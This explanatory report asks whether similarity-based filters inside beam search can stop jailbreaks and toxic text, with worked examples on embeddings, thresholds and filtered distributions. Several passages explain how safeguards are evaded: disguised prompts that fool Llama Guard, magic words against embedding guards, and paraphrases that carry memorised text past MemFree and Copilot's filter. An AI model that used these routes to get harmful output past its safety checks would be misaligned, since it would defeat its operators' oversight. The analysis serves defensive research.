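# Can Similarity Filters in Beam Search Stop Jailbreaks and Toxic Output?

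## What is a decoding-time filter, and what does an adversarial prompt do?

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure called decoding picks the token to add. A decoding-time filter checks the text during this procedure and rejects continuations that look unsafe. A similarity filter compares each continuation with a collection of unwanted texts stored by its operator, called demonstration examples, and rejects the continuation if it is too similar to any of them.

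Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Real-time Safeguarding the Text Generation of Large Language Model*, built the best-known similarity filter, LLMSafeGuard, and reported a large drop in toxic output. They tested it on sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations and on passages from well-known books, but not on jailbreak prompts, which are built to make a safety-trained model produce content it would otherwise refuse. Their published tests therefore don't show whether a similarity filter stops jailbreaks. Finding out requires either running the experiment or inferring the answer from how the filter works and how related defences perform.

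### How a model's probabilities become text

In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model receives the words "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The decoder adds one word to the context, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on everything before it.

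Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "the" comes up about a third of the time. Greedy decoding considers only the next token and never revises a choice, so a likely first word can lead into a stretch where nothing is very likely.

Beam search partly solves this problem by keeping the K most probable partial texts, called candidates, at each step instead of one. The decoder extends each candidate with every token in the vocabulary, computes the probability of each extended text, and keeps the K most probable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and K = 2, the decoder produces 100,000 extended texts per step and immediately discards all but two.

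This small example uses K = 2, the prompt "The driver", and invented probabilities. The model assigns probability to only a few words at each step.

| Step | Partial text | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shouted | 0.50 | yes |
| 1 | waved | 0.40 | yes |
| 1 | left | 0.10 | no |
| 2 | waved to | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 | yes |
| 2 | shouted at | 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 | yes |
| 2 | shouted and | 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.175 | no |
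| 2 | shouted loudly | 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125 | no |
| 2 | waved and | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 | no |
| 3 | waved to us | 0.36 × 0.50 = 0.18 | yes |
| 3 | shouted at us | 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 | yes |
| 3 | waved to them | 0.36 × 0.30 = 0.108 | no |
| 3 | waved to me | 0.36 × 0.20 = 0.072 | no |
| 3 | shouted at them | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 | no |
| 3 | shouted at me | 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 | no |

Greedy decoding would have committed to "shouted" at the first step and finished with "shouted at us", at 0.12. Beam search kept "waved" alive for one more step and found a text half as probable again. (Real software adds logarithms instead of multiplying, since the product of several hundred small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store. The ranking comes out the same.)

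If a filter in the second step rejects "shouted at", the next text in the ranking, "shouted and", takes its place at 0.175. The filter only removes the model's suggestions and doesn't write any text itself. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) says that beam search concentrates its effort on a thin region of high-probability continuations, so the filter checks only texts near the top of the ranking.

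Beams are usually narrow. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives beam widths of K = 2 to K = 5 as normally sufficient, and *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) cites earlier findings that output quality falls once the beam grows past a certain size. Most chat systems probably do not use beam search at all, which is a bigger problem for a filter of this kind. Aboulalaâ (2026) writes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that conversational systems have largely abandoned it because the most probable text tends to be bland and repetitive. He names top-p sampling as the usual default, in which the decoder draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9. He offers no survey of deployed systems to support this, though *Foundations of Large Language Models* also describes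 sampling as the more common choice for open-ended text.

The checking step could work with a different decoder. Dong and colleagues describe a greedy version of theirs, and a sampling decoder could draw again after a rejection. But sampling would produce different texts for the filter to check, so a result measured with beam search may not hold for sampling.

### Where a filter can sit

An operator can filter the prompt before the model starts, the output during decoding, or the finished response before the user receives it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and comparison of defences against jailbreaks, groups these defences in the same way.

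A prompt filter saves computation because the model generates nothing for a blocked prompt. Its weakness is that it must predict harm from the request, before there is any output to check. Some early prompt filters looked for text to which a language model assigns very low probability. Wang and colleagues note that this works only against attacks that leave unreadable strings in the prompt, and that attacks which hide a harmful request inside an innocent-looking one are still generally hard for prompt filters to catch.

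A filter on the finished response checks the text the user would receive, regardless of how the prompt elicited it. But it can't run until the response is complete, so the operator must either delay the whole answer or show the user text that hasn't been checked.

A filter inside decoding can act before the harmful passage is complete, and it can either block the text or redirect the model to a different continuation. However, it runs many times per response and has to work on fragments. In the classification by Wang and colleagues, defences at this stage examine the model's internal states or gradients (which show how a change in input or weights would change the output). A similarity filter works at the same stage but examines the candidate text, so it needs control of the decoder but no knowledge of the network's internal workings.

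There is some evidence that checking during decoding helps. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) describes a defence that checks the partial response at a random 20% of decoding steps and replaces the answer with a refusal if any check fails. In its experiments, this was substantially more effective than a single check on the completed text. The check uses a second, safety-enhanced model rather than stored examples, so the result supports checking early but provides little evidence about checking by similarity.

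### Comparing, classifying and reweighting

A similarity filter turns each candidate and each demonstration example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts used in similar ways near each other. It then measures how closely the candidate's embedding aligns with each example's and rejects the candidate if the closest match reaches a set threshold. To cover a new kind of unwanted text, the operator adds examples of it. This requires no training, which Dong and colleagues claim is the approach's main attraction. The concern is that what the filter can catch depends on which examples the collection contains and how well the embeddings capture similarity in meaning.

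A list of banned words is the crudest filter of this kind, and it works poorly. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) set the probability of every word on a list of slurs and swearwords to zero in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. For 88% of openings that were already toxic, the unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. The ban lowered that figure to 81%. Comparing embeddings should work better than exact matching, and the usefulness of a similarity filter depends on how much better.

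A trained classifier also starts from labelled examples, but it uses them to learn a boundary between safe and unsafe text, which it can apply to text that may not closely resemble any of the examples. A guard model is a classifier, separate from the model it protects, that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Classifiers can also run during decoding. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes ShieldHead, which attaches a small scoring component to the language model's output layer and prunes high-risk candidates at each step. The drawback of trained classifiers is that they need training data and have to be retrained when the operator's idea of "unsafe" changes.

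Reweighting methods reject nothing outright. They change the probabilities before the decoder chooses. In the common form that Dong and colleagues set out, the new probability of a token *x* after the text *c* is

$$p(x \mid c, a) \propto p(x \mid c) \times p(a \mid x),$$

where *a* is the property the operator wants, such as being non-toxic, and an external model supplies the estimate *p(a | x)*. Take the first step of the beam search above and suppose the external model rates "shouted" at 0.2 and the other two words at 0.9. The products are 0.10, 0.36 and 0.09. Rescaled to add up to one, "shouted" falls from 0.50 to about 0.18 and "waved" rises from 0.40 to about 0.65. "Shouted" is still possible, only less likely, whereas a filter that rejected it would have removed it altogether.

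Other reweighting methods differ mainly in where the correction comes from. Immune, which *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) summarises, adds a weighted safety score to the logarithm of the model's probability. This is the same formula in logarithmic form, since adding logarithms amounts to multiplying. SafeDecoding, as *Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes it, strengthens safety-oriented continuations and weakens harmful ones. ROSE, one of the baselines in *TERM* (2026), gives the model a prompt that asks for unsafe behaviour and then suppresses whatever that prompt makes more likely.

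Dong and colleagues object that reweighting alters every token, including the great majority that were harmless, and so makes the text worse. Rejection keeps the model's ranking of the candidates that pass. This argument is fair as long as good candidates remain near the top.

### Inviting toxicity and defeating a safeguard

The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are the first halves of sentences that Gehman and colleagues took from web pages, and none were written as attacks. Some are already offensive, but many are innocent. For about half of the innocent ones, GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3 each produced at least one toxic continuation in 25. Models of that period only continued text in the style of their training data, some of which was toxic. Dong and colleagues ran their toxicity test on one of these models, GPT-2-medium. It had not been trained to refuse, so the prompts had no refusals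 to overcome.

A jailbreak prompt presupposes a model whose developers have trained it to decline harmful requests. Wang and colleagues divide such prompts by origin and form: some people write them by hand, some come out of an automated search, other language models compose some, some disguise the request, and some spread it over several turns of conversation. What unites them is the aim, which Wang and colleagues write as

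$$\sup_{P}\ \Pr_{R \sim \mathrm{LLM}(P)}\left[\mathrm{JUDGE}(R, G) = \mathrm{True}\right].$$

The attacker looks for the prompt *P* most likely to produce a response *R* that meets the harmful goal *G*, as decided by a judge.

The "sup", short for supremum, is there because an attacker looks for the best prompt they can find, whereas the toxicity tests measure how a filter does on average over a fixed set of sentence openings. A filter that misses 1% of harmful outputs would do very well on those tests. But if its misses are independent, someone who can obtain a hundred different harmful outputs from the model will still get at least one past it about 63% of the time.

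Jailbreaks and toxic output also differ in content. Perspective API, the commercial service that both Gehman and Dong used to score text, counts a comment as toxic if it is rude or unreasonable enough that other people would probably quit the conversation. Calm, well-organised instructions for a serious crime are not rude. There is no particular reason to expect a filter stocked with insults to catch them, and a toxicity score would not show that it had failed. An operator could stock the filter with harmful instructions instead, but that would be a different filter from the one Dong and colleagues tested for toxicity.

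The similarity filter has one advantage against adversarial prompts. Wang and colleagues count an attack on a defended system as successful only if the response is harmful and the defence lets it through, so overcoming the model's refusal is not enough. If the filter compares only the output with its examples, the prompt can affect the filter only through the text the model goes on to write.

### The attacker and the measures

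This report assumes an attacker who can try as many prompts as they like but cannot change the model's weights or the decoder. This excludes people who run an open-weight model on their own machines, since they can switch the filter off. The attacker may or may not know that a similarity filter is in use, or which examples it holds. Full knowledge is plausible because Dong and colleagues released their code and dataset.

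Five measures recur in tests of these defences.

- A **false negative** is unsafe text that the filter accepts.
- A **false positive** is harmless text that the filter rejects. In a prompt filter this costs the user an answer, while inside beam search it may cost no more than a change of wording, so false positive rates for the two kinds of filter are not directly comparable.
- The **toxicity score** is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a reader is to find a text toxic.
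- **Perplexity** measures how improbable a language model finds a text, averaged over its tokens, and researchers usually read a lower value as more fluent. In the worked example "waved to us" has a perplexity of about 1.8 and "shouted at us" about 2.0.
- The **attack success rate**, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains harmful output.

Researchers count ASR in different ways. Wang and colleagues count attempts rather than requests, which can greatly change the figure. If an attack works once in every ten tries on every request, its ASR is 10% by attempts and 100% by requests.

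## Can the filter recognise toxic text worded unlike its examples?

A similarity filter should catch toxic text that reuses the words and subject of a stored example, and it will catch some paraphrases. It is much less likely to catch an implied insult, and it may reject harmless text about the same subject. Dong and colleagues tested LLMSafeGuard with different thresholds and different shares of its examples, but they did not test rewordings, so the evidence comes from toxicity classifiers and other defences that depend on examples.

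### Cosine similarity and the nearest example

The model that produces embeddings is called an encoder. One common encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, produces 768 numbers for any text. If the numbers are read as coordinates, each text becomes an arrow from the origin, and cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|} = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

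For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96. Doubling the first list to (6, 8) doesn't change the similarity, because the formula divides by the lengths.

Write *e(c)* for the embedding of a candidate, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ for the demonstration examples and *τ* for the threshold. The filter rejects the candidate if

$$\max_{j}\ \cos\big(e(c),\, e(d_j)\big) \ge \tau.$$

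Whether a candidate passes the filter depends only on its similarity to the nearest example. With a threshold of 0.3, a candidate that scores 0.29 against each of a thousand insults passes, but a single score of 0.31 would block it.

This formula has no term for harm. An embedding reflects a text's subject, vocabulary and tone together, and hostility is only one part of that mix. The filter rejects any text whose embedding lies within a set angle of a stored example's, about 73 degrees at a threshold of 0.3 and 60 degrees at 0.5. It therefore detects toxicity only to the extent that toxic texts fall within that angle of an example and harmless texts do not. Since every stored example is toxic, the filter also has no information about which harmless texts are close to the examples.

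In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a region 73 degrees wide covers only a small fraction of directions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.036, so they are extremely unlikely to score 0.3 by chance. The same is true of unrelated texts only if the encoder spreads texts evenly over the available directions, and many encoders don't.

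### One insult in four wordings

Suppose that the filter holds one example, "You're a useless cook and your food is disgusting." The similarities below are invented.

| Candidate | Similarity | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy: "You are a useless cook and your meals are disgusting." | 0.92 | rejected | rejected |
| Polite paraphrase: "I'm sorry to say that you have no talent for cooking." | 0.44 | rejected | wrongly passed |
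| Implied insult: "I see the dog wouldn't touch it either." | 0.12 | wrongly passed | wrongly passed |
| News report: "A judge on the show called one contestant a useless cook and her food disgusting." | 0.68 | wrongly rejected | wrongly rejected |

The lower threshold does better here because it catches the paraphrase, but no threshold classifies all four texts correctly. The news report scores higher than two of the three insults, so any threshold high enough to pass it also passes those two. A threshold low enough to catch the remark about the dog would probably also reject restaurant reviews and recipes.

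The operator could add the remark about the dog to the examples. The filter would then catch it next time, but it might also reject a pet owner's complaint that the dog won't touch its new food. The words are harmless in most settings, and the insult depends on who has just served dinner. (Some operators may want to block quoted insults too, in which case rejecting the news report is no mistake.)

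### Datasets of implied toxicity

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) is the largest early collection of toxic text without toxic words. The researchers gave GPT-3 sets of example sentences about 13 minority groups and collected its continuations. This produced 274,186 statements, about half meant to be toxic and half harmless. By their count, 98.2% contain no profanity or slurs.

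They then tested two toxicity classifiers before and after training them further on part of ToxiGen. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a classifier gives a random toxic statement a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. These are the results for HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language:

| Test set | Before | After training on ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
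| ToxiGen statements checked by people | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Social Bias Frames (social media posts) | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (Twitter posts) | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DynaHate (written to fool a classifier) | 0.47 | 0.66 |

The starting score on ToxiGen is low partly because Hartvigsen and colleagues generated some of the statements to fool HateBERT. However, the classifier did about as badly on Twitter posts written by people, so implied hate was a real weakness.

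The second column matters more for a similarity filter. Hartvigsen and colleagues kept near copies out of the test by requiring that no training statement had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any test statement. HateBERT still scored 0.96, so it had learned to do more than recognise near copies. But the training and test statements came from the same model and the same kinds of prompt. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, which people wrote, training on up to about 28,000 ToxiGen statements raised the score by only 0.07. A filter that only compares candidates with its examples, rather than learning from them, will probably gain no more on implied hate from another source.

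A filter's examples may also contain little implied toxicity. Hartvigsen and colleagues measured the share of each earlier dataset that was free of explicit words. It was 96.8% in the Implicit Hate Corpus (22,584 posts), but only 30.2% and 26.1% in two widely used collections of 24,802 and 80,000 tweets. An operator who fills the filter from either of those collections will mostly store examples that contain swearing.

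The filter could also produce false positives. Hateful posts often name the group they attack, and in some datasets few other posts mention that group. Hartvigsen and colleagues cite an analysis in which over 93% of the posts mentioning Jewish people in Social Bias Frames were toxic. Classifiers trained on such data tend to treat the group's name itself as a sign of toxicity. A similarity filter that uses the same posts as examples could make the same mistake, because a harmless sentence about a group shares its subject with the hateful ones. ToxiGen would be a good test of this, because it has roughly 10,000 toxic and 10,000 harmless statements for each group.

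Later work has found the same problem in stronger systems. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises research that used reinforcement learning to train language models to produce many kinds of implicit toxicity that standard classifiers missed. It also cites a finding that GPT-4o often misread hateful metaphors. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models may do better, but the encoders in similarity filters are far smaller than GPT-4o, so there is little reason to expect them to outperform it.

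### How far a set of examples reaches

The closest available test of generalisation comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which measured how well defenders can block a type of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples of it. The researchers gave each defence between one and 25 successful examples of each of six types of jailbreak. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variants for each type, which the defences used as additional examples. The researchers then tested each defence on new attacks of the same types and on altered versions that the defender had not seen.

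One of their five defences used embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the encoder LLMSafeGuard also uses. They trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) to separate the embeddings of about 5,000 to 6,000 attack prompts from those of 6,000 harmless ones. The classifier has an advantage over a similarity filter because it also learns from harmless text.

The embedding defence still lowered the attack success rate on altered attacks, but it lost much more of its effect than a guard model that Peng and colleagues trained further on the same examples. With one example of each type, that guard model cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar attacks and 93.6% on altered ones.

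Another of the five defences used the same small encoder and cosine similarity to find the five stored attacks nearest to a new prompt, then showed them to a guard model, which made the decision. It held up better on altered attacks than the embedding classifier did. This suggests that the encoder could find relevant examples, but that its embeddings alone were not enough to classify prompts reliably. The guard model's own training may explain some of the difference, though, because it could recognise many harmful prompts without any examples.

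All of these defences check prompts, while LLMSafeGuard checks output. Jailbreak prompts also vary in different ways than insults do. The result is evidence that embeddings generalise less well than a trained guard, but it doesn't give an error rate for toxic output.

Trained guards also have gaps. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama Guard, a widely used guard model from Meta, 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts, and it caught 72% of them. When they disguised the same requests, it caught 50% of those inside a template of innocent-looking instructions, 20% of those inside computer code and 12% of those in an encoded form. These disguises change a text far more than a paraphrase does, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to an estimate for reworded insults. But they show how badly a detector can do on a form of text missing from its training data, even when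 the request is the same.

AdaptiveGuard, their proposed remedy, is a small classifier that also measures how far a new prompt lies from everything in its training data. If the distance is large, the system treats the prompt as a possible new attack and updates itself. After updating on ten types of attack in turn, it caught on average between 98% and 100% of new prompts of the type it had just learned, depending on when the updates stopped. The experiment therefore shows that a guard can quickly learn to catch a new type of attack once it has examples, but not that learning one type prepares it for the next. The distance measure also benefited from training that included 17,176 jailbreak prompts from another collection.

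AdaptiveGuard treats an unfamiliar prompt as suspicious, whereas a similarity filter accepts any candidate that is far from its examples. Because the filter has only toxic examples, it can't distinguish harmless text from text that is toxic in a new way. To do so, it would also need a collection of harmless text, and even then much ordinary writing would count as unfamiliar.

Among prompt filters, Prompt-G is the most similar to LLMSafeGuard and has the most impressive main result. Pingua et al. (2024), in *Mitigating adversarial manipulation in LLMs*, stored 666 jailbreak prompts and 390 harmful questions in a vector database, which is built to find similar embeddings. If a user's question is close to a stored one and the accompanying instructions are close to a stored jailbreak, the system replaces the instructions with safe ones. It flagged 188 of 190 harmful questions and 3 of 50 harmless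 ones.

Those results provide little evidence about whether the filter can recognise reworded text. Pingua et al. say the test questions came from the same research collection as the stored ones, so many of them may have had an identical or very similar question in the database. If so, the experiment mostly measured whether the system could look up questions it already had.

The reported attack success rate of 2.08% is also misleading. It equals 5 errors in 240 questions, but three of those errors were harmless questions that the system flagged, not attacks. The system missed 2 of the 190 harmful questions, or 1.05%. That isn't an attack success rate either, because the language model might still have refused to answer those two.

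PeerJ's reviewers raised some of these problems (*Review History*, 2024). One could not tell how Pingua et al. had calculated attack success or whether the harmful outputs were real attacks, and found no formula for similarity. The other suggested discussing how the system would handle different attacks. The published version includes the formula and standard accuracy measures, but it leaves other types of attack to future work.

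### Encoders that crowd texts together

A threshold of 0.3 is stricter with some encoders than with others. *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026) summarises Ethayarajh's (2019) finding that the embeddings inside several well-known language models point into a narrow cone rather than in all directions, a property called anisotropy. Within such a cone, even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports such similarities of 0.4 to 0.7 for encoders in the family of BERT, a language model from 2018. A similarity filter that used one of those encoders with a threshold of 0.3 would reject almost everything.

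Uneven embeddings can cause a subtler problem called hubness, in which a few embeddings are similar to many others. If one of the demonstration examples were a hub, it alone could cause a large share of the false positives. An operator could check for this by counting how many harmless texts the filter rejects because of each example.

LLMSafeGuard may be less exposed than these figures suggest. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders and seven datasets. Cosine similarity did as well as any alternative on encoders that spread texts evenly, which included those commonly trained for search and similarity. Since all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is such an encoder, cosine is probably a reasonable choice for it.

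There is also a cheap correction. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, found that every embedding from a given model contains nearly the same component *μ*, the average over all texts. Their preferred method removes the part of each embedding that points in this shared direction:

$$e' = e - (e\cdot\hat{\mu})\,\hat{\mu}, \qquad \hat{\mu} = \mu / \|\mu\|.$$

In an invented example with three embeddings, the first coordinate is the shared direction. The stored insult is (0.8, 0.6, 0), a paraphrase of it is (0.8, 0.48, 0.36) and an unrelated text is (0.8, 0, 0.6). Before the correction, the insult has a similarity of 0.93 with the paraphrase and 0.64 with the unrelated text. The correction removes the first coordinate, which lowers these similarities to 0.80 and 0. The paraphrase is then much easier to distinguish from the unrelated text, but the operator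 has to choose a new threshold because all the scores have changed.

Across 38 models, this correction clearly improved classification on 29 and made none clearly worse. Full whitening, which goes further by evening out the variation in every direction, hurt every model Ren and colleagues tried it on. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) likewise describes a trade-off in which a more even spread helps similarity search but can hurt classification.

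Security is another reason to make the correction. *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can exploit this unevenness against embedding-based safeguards. But the correction would not fix the errors in the cooking example. Removing what all texts have in common makes the scores easier to interpret, but it gives the encoder no new information about why a remark about a dog is an insult.

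### More examples, better examples or a learned direction

The simplest response to these problems is to store more examples. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, most defences improved as they received more attacks to learn from. But adding examples to a similarity filter can only enlarge the region it rejects. If each example wrongly rejects 0.01% of harmless candidates, a thousand examples whose regions don't overlap would wrongly reject 10%. Real regions overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it can't fall as the list grows unless the operator also raises the threshold. By contrast, training a classifier on a new example can move its boundary in either direction.

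Language models can easily write the extra examples, which are worth having, but they helped the embedding defence much less than the guard model. When Peng and colleagues went from no machine-written variants to 1,000 per type of attack, the attack success rate roughly halved against the embedding defence and fell ninefold against the guard model, from 12% to about 1.3%.

Mislabelled examples are a bigger concern for a similarity filter than for a classifier, which can average out some wrong labels. A similarity filter that stores a harmless sentence as a toxic example will reject that sentence and everything near it. In a small check of ToxiGen's ordinary generation method, Hartvigsen and colleagues had people rate statements that GPT-3 wrote from 62 toxic prompts, and the raters agreed that the statement was toxic in only 67.7% of cases. Someone would have to check the machine-written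 examples before adding them, so generating them would save less work.

Another option is to train the encoder to place toxic texts close together even when their wording differs. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) pursues this for implied hate. In principle this addresses the underlying problem, because a cooking insult and a remark about a dog could then be neighbours. But the training may not generalise well, since the ToxiGen results show that HateBERT's training carried over only weakly to hate from other sources. This option also requires the training that a similarity filter is meant to avoid.

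The most developed alternative replaces the list of examples with a single direction. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, call their method SASA and use the language model's own internal representation of the text instead of a separate encoder. They took about 2 million online comments with toxicity ratings from people, and split them into 1.4 million that had a rating of exactly zero and 0.6 million with any higher rating. From these they computed the average representation of the harmless comments, *μ*₁, the average of the toxic ones, *μ*₂, and their shared pattern of variation, *Σ*. The model's representation *g* of a new text counts as harmless if

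$$w\cdot(g-b) > 0, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}.$$

A simplified example, which ignores *Σ*, shows why this differs from comparing with the nearest insult. The first coordinate represents talk about cooking and the second represents hostility. If harmless comments average (5, 1) and toxic ones (5, 7), then *w* = (0, −3) and *b* = (5, 4). The cooking coordinate doesn't affect the score because both groups talk about cooking equally. A friendly recipe at (5, 1) scores +9 and passes. The cosine similarity between the same recipe and an insult at (5, 7) is 0.73, so a similarity filter would reject the recipe at either threshold in the earlier table.

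SASA applies this during sampling. At each step, it raises or lowers the probability of each likely next token according to how far that token would move the text towards the harmless side. Ko and colleagues tested it on the RealToxicityPrompts openings that most reliably draw toxic continuations. Without SASA, the 2023 model Llama-2-7B wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 97.4% of these openings. With SASA at its strongest setting, it did so for 44.7%, and perplexity rose from 5.3 to 7.2. For the newer, safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share fell from 89.2% to 17.1%.

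These are large reductions, and they suggest that harmless examples are worth as much as toxic ones. They probably say more about open insults than implied ones. When Ko and colleagues added a ban on 403 offensive words to the strongest setting on Llama-2-7B, the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations fell further, from an average of 0.43 to 0.18. Much of what SASA had let through must therefore have depended on words from an ordinary list of obscenities. (The ban was expensive, raising perplexity to 19.7.)

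A learned direction can also miss an implied insult, for the same reason that a list of examples can. If the model represents the remark about the dog as low in hostility, say at (3, 2) in the simplified example, the remark scores +6 and passes. Ko and colleagues' toxicity scores might not reveal such misses. The scores come from Perspective API, one of the classifiers that Hartvigsen and colleagues fooled with implied hate, so a model that had switched from open insults to implied ones could still receive low toxicity scores.

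## What does beam search produce after the filter rejects its first choices?

Beam search replaces a rejected candidate with the next most probable one that passes the filter. The replacement is usually harmless after an ordinary prompt, because most of the model's likely outputs are harmless. After an adversarial prompt, the replacement may well be the same harmful content in wording that the filter misses.

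### The model's output without the rejected texts

The easiest decoder to analyse samples a complete text, checks it, and samples again if the filter rejects it. Let *p(y | x)* be the probability that the model writes the text *y* after the prompt *x*, and let *A(y)* be 1 if the filter accepts *y* and 0 if it doesn't. This decoder produces *y* with probability

$$p_A(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,A(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,A(y')}.$$

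The denominator is the total probability that the model writes a text the filter accepts. Dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to one and keeps their proportions, so a text that was three times as likely as another still is. Any harmful text the filter misses also becomes more likely.

In this invented example, the filter rejects 95% of toxic texts that resemble its demonstration examples, 10% of paraphrased toxic texts, and 5% of harmless texts. "Before" is the model's unfiltered output, "passed" is the part the filter accepts, and "after" is that part rescaled to 100%.

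| Kind of text | Ordinary prompt: before | Passed | After | Adversarial prompt: before | Passed | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, resembles the examples | 10% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 90% | 4.5% | 33% |
| Paraphrased toxicity | 1% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 8% | 7.2% | 53% |
| Harmless | 89% | 84.55% | 98.4% | 2% | 1.9% | 14% |

With the filter, toxic text falls from 11% to 1.6% for the ordinary prompt, but only from 98% to 86% for the adversarial prompt. More than half of the final output for the adversarial prompt is paraphrased toxic text, up from 8% in the model's unfiltered output.

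The same filter cuts the ratio of toxic to harmless text by a factor of about 7.5 for the ordinary prompt and about 8 for the adversarial one. But the adversarial prompt starts with 49 toxic texts for every harmless one, so about six toxic texts remain for each harmless one. The filter lets through about one toxic text in eight, and it would have to let through only about one in 3,000 to make the adversarial prompt's output as clean as the ordinary prompt's.

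A filter that acts on partial texts during decoding changes the result in another way. Suppose that two openings are equally likely, and that the filter rejects 90% of the continuations of the first and none of the second. If the decoder resamples whole texts, the first opening appears in only about 9% of the output. If it resamples only the next few words, the first opening still appears in half of the output, because the decoder keeps the opening and replaces only the rejected continuation.

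### The most probable survivor

Beam search looks for the most probable texts in this filtered distribution rather than sampling from it, so the outcome depends on which individual text is most probable among those that pass the filter.

To continue the earlier example of cooking insults, suppose a hostile prompt leaves the model with four possible replies to a dinner host. All the numbers are invented.

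| Reply | Model's probability | Similarity to the stored insult |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a useless cook and your meals are disgusting." | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| "I'm sorry to say that you have no talent for cooking." | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| "I see the dog wouldn't touch it either." | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| "Thank you for dinner." | 0.05 | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a decoder that resamples would produce the thank-you one time in six. A beam search that finds the most probable reply that passes the filter would return the second reply, an open insult, every time. With a stricter threshold of 0.3, resampling would produce the thank-you one time in three, but beam search would return the remark about the dog, which is an implied insult.

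The same property helps after an ordinary prompt. If the most probable text that passes the filter is harmless, beam search returns it instead of the less probable toxic texts that sampling would occasionally produce.

Beam search can also find texts that sampling would almost never produce. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a version that looks for passages a model has memorised from *The Da Vinci Code*. Using about as much computation as 20 samples, it found some passages that wouldn't be expected to appear in 100,000 random attempts. That procedure was searching for a known text, which a safety filter does not do, but the comparison shows that a search can easily find a harmful text that sampling would very rarely produce.

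### What gets past a copying filter

The closest experiments on what a model writes after a rejection test copying from training data. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a decoding filter called MemFree that stops a model from repeating its training data word for word. At each step, MemFree checks whether the proposed token would complete a ten-token sequence on a list taken from the training data. If it would, the filter sets that token's probability to zero and the model picks another, so no listed sequence can appear in the output.

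They tested it on GPT-Neo, a family of models with up to 6 billion parameters whose training data is public. Each model received the first 50 tokens of a training passage and wrote the next 50. The filter made the output less similar to the original passage, especially where the unfiltered model would have copied closely. But average similarity remained around 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the researchers counted anything above 0.75 as a copy.

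Some outputs were still copies that a reader would recognise at once. After a rejection, a model could misspell a word, change the punctuation or write "&" for "and", and then continue the memorised passage. Changing about one token in every ten was enough to pass the filter. In 0.16% of samples, the filter even made the output clearly more similar to the original, because the model's second choice led back to the passage.

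This happened without anyone attacking the filter. Ippolito and colleagues also found it in Copilot, GitHub's code assistant, which had an option to block suggestions that matched public code. When given the start of a frequently copied file, Copilot sometimes reproduced the rest with different capitalization or spacing, and the filter didn't block it. Prompts that called for a different style also got copied code past the filter.

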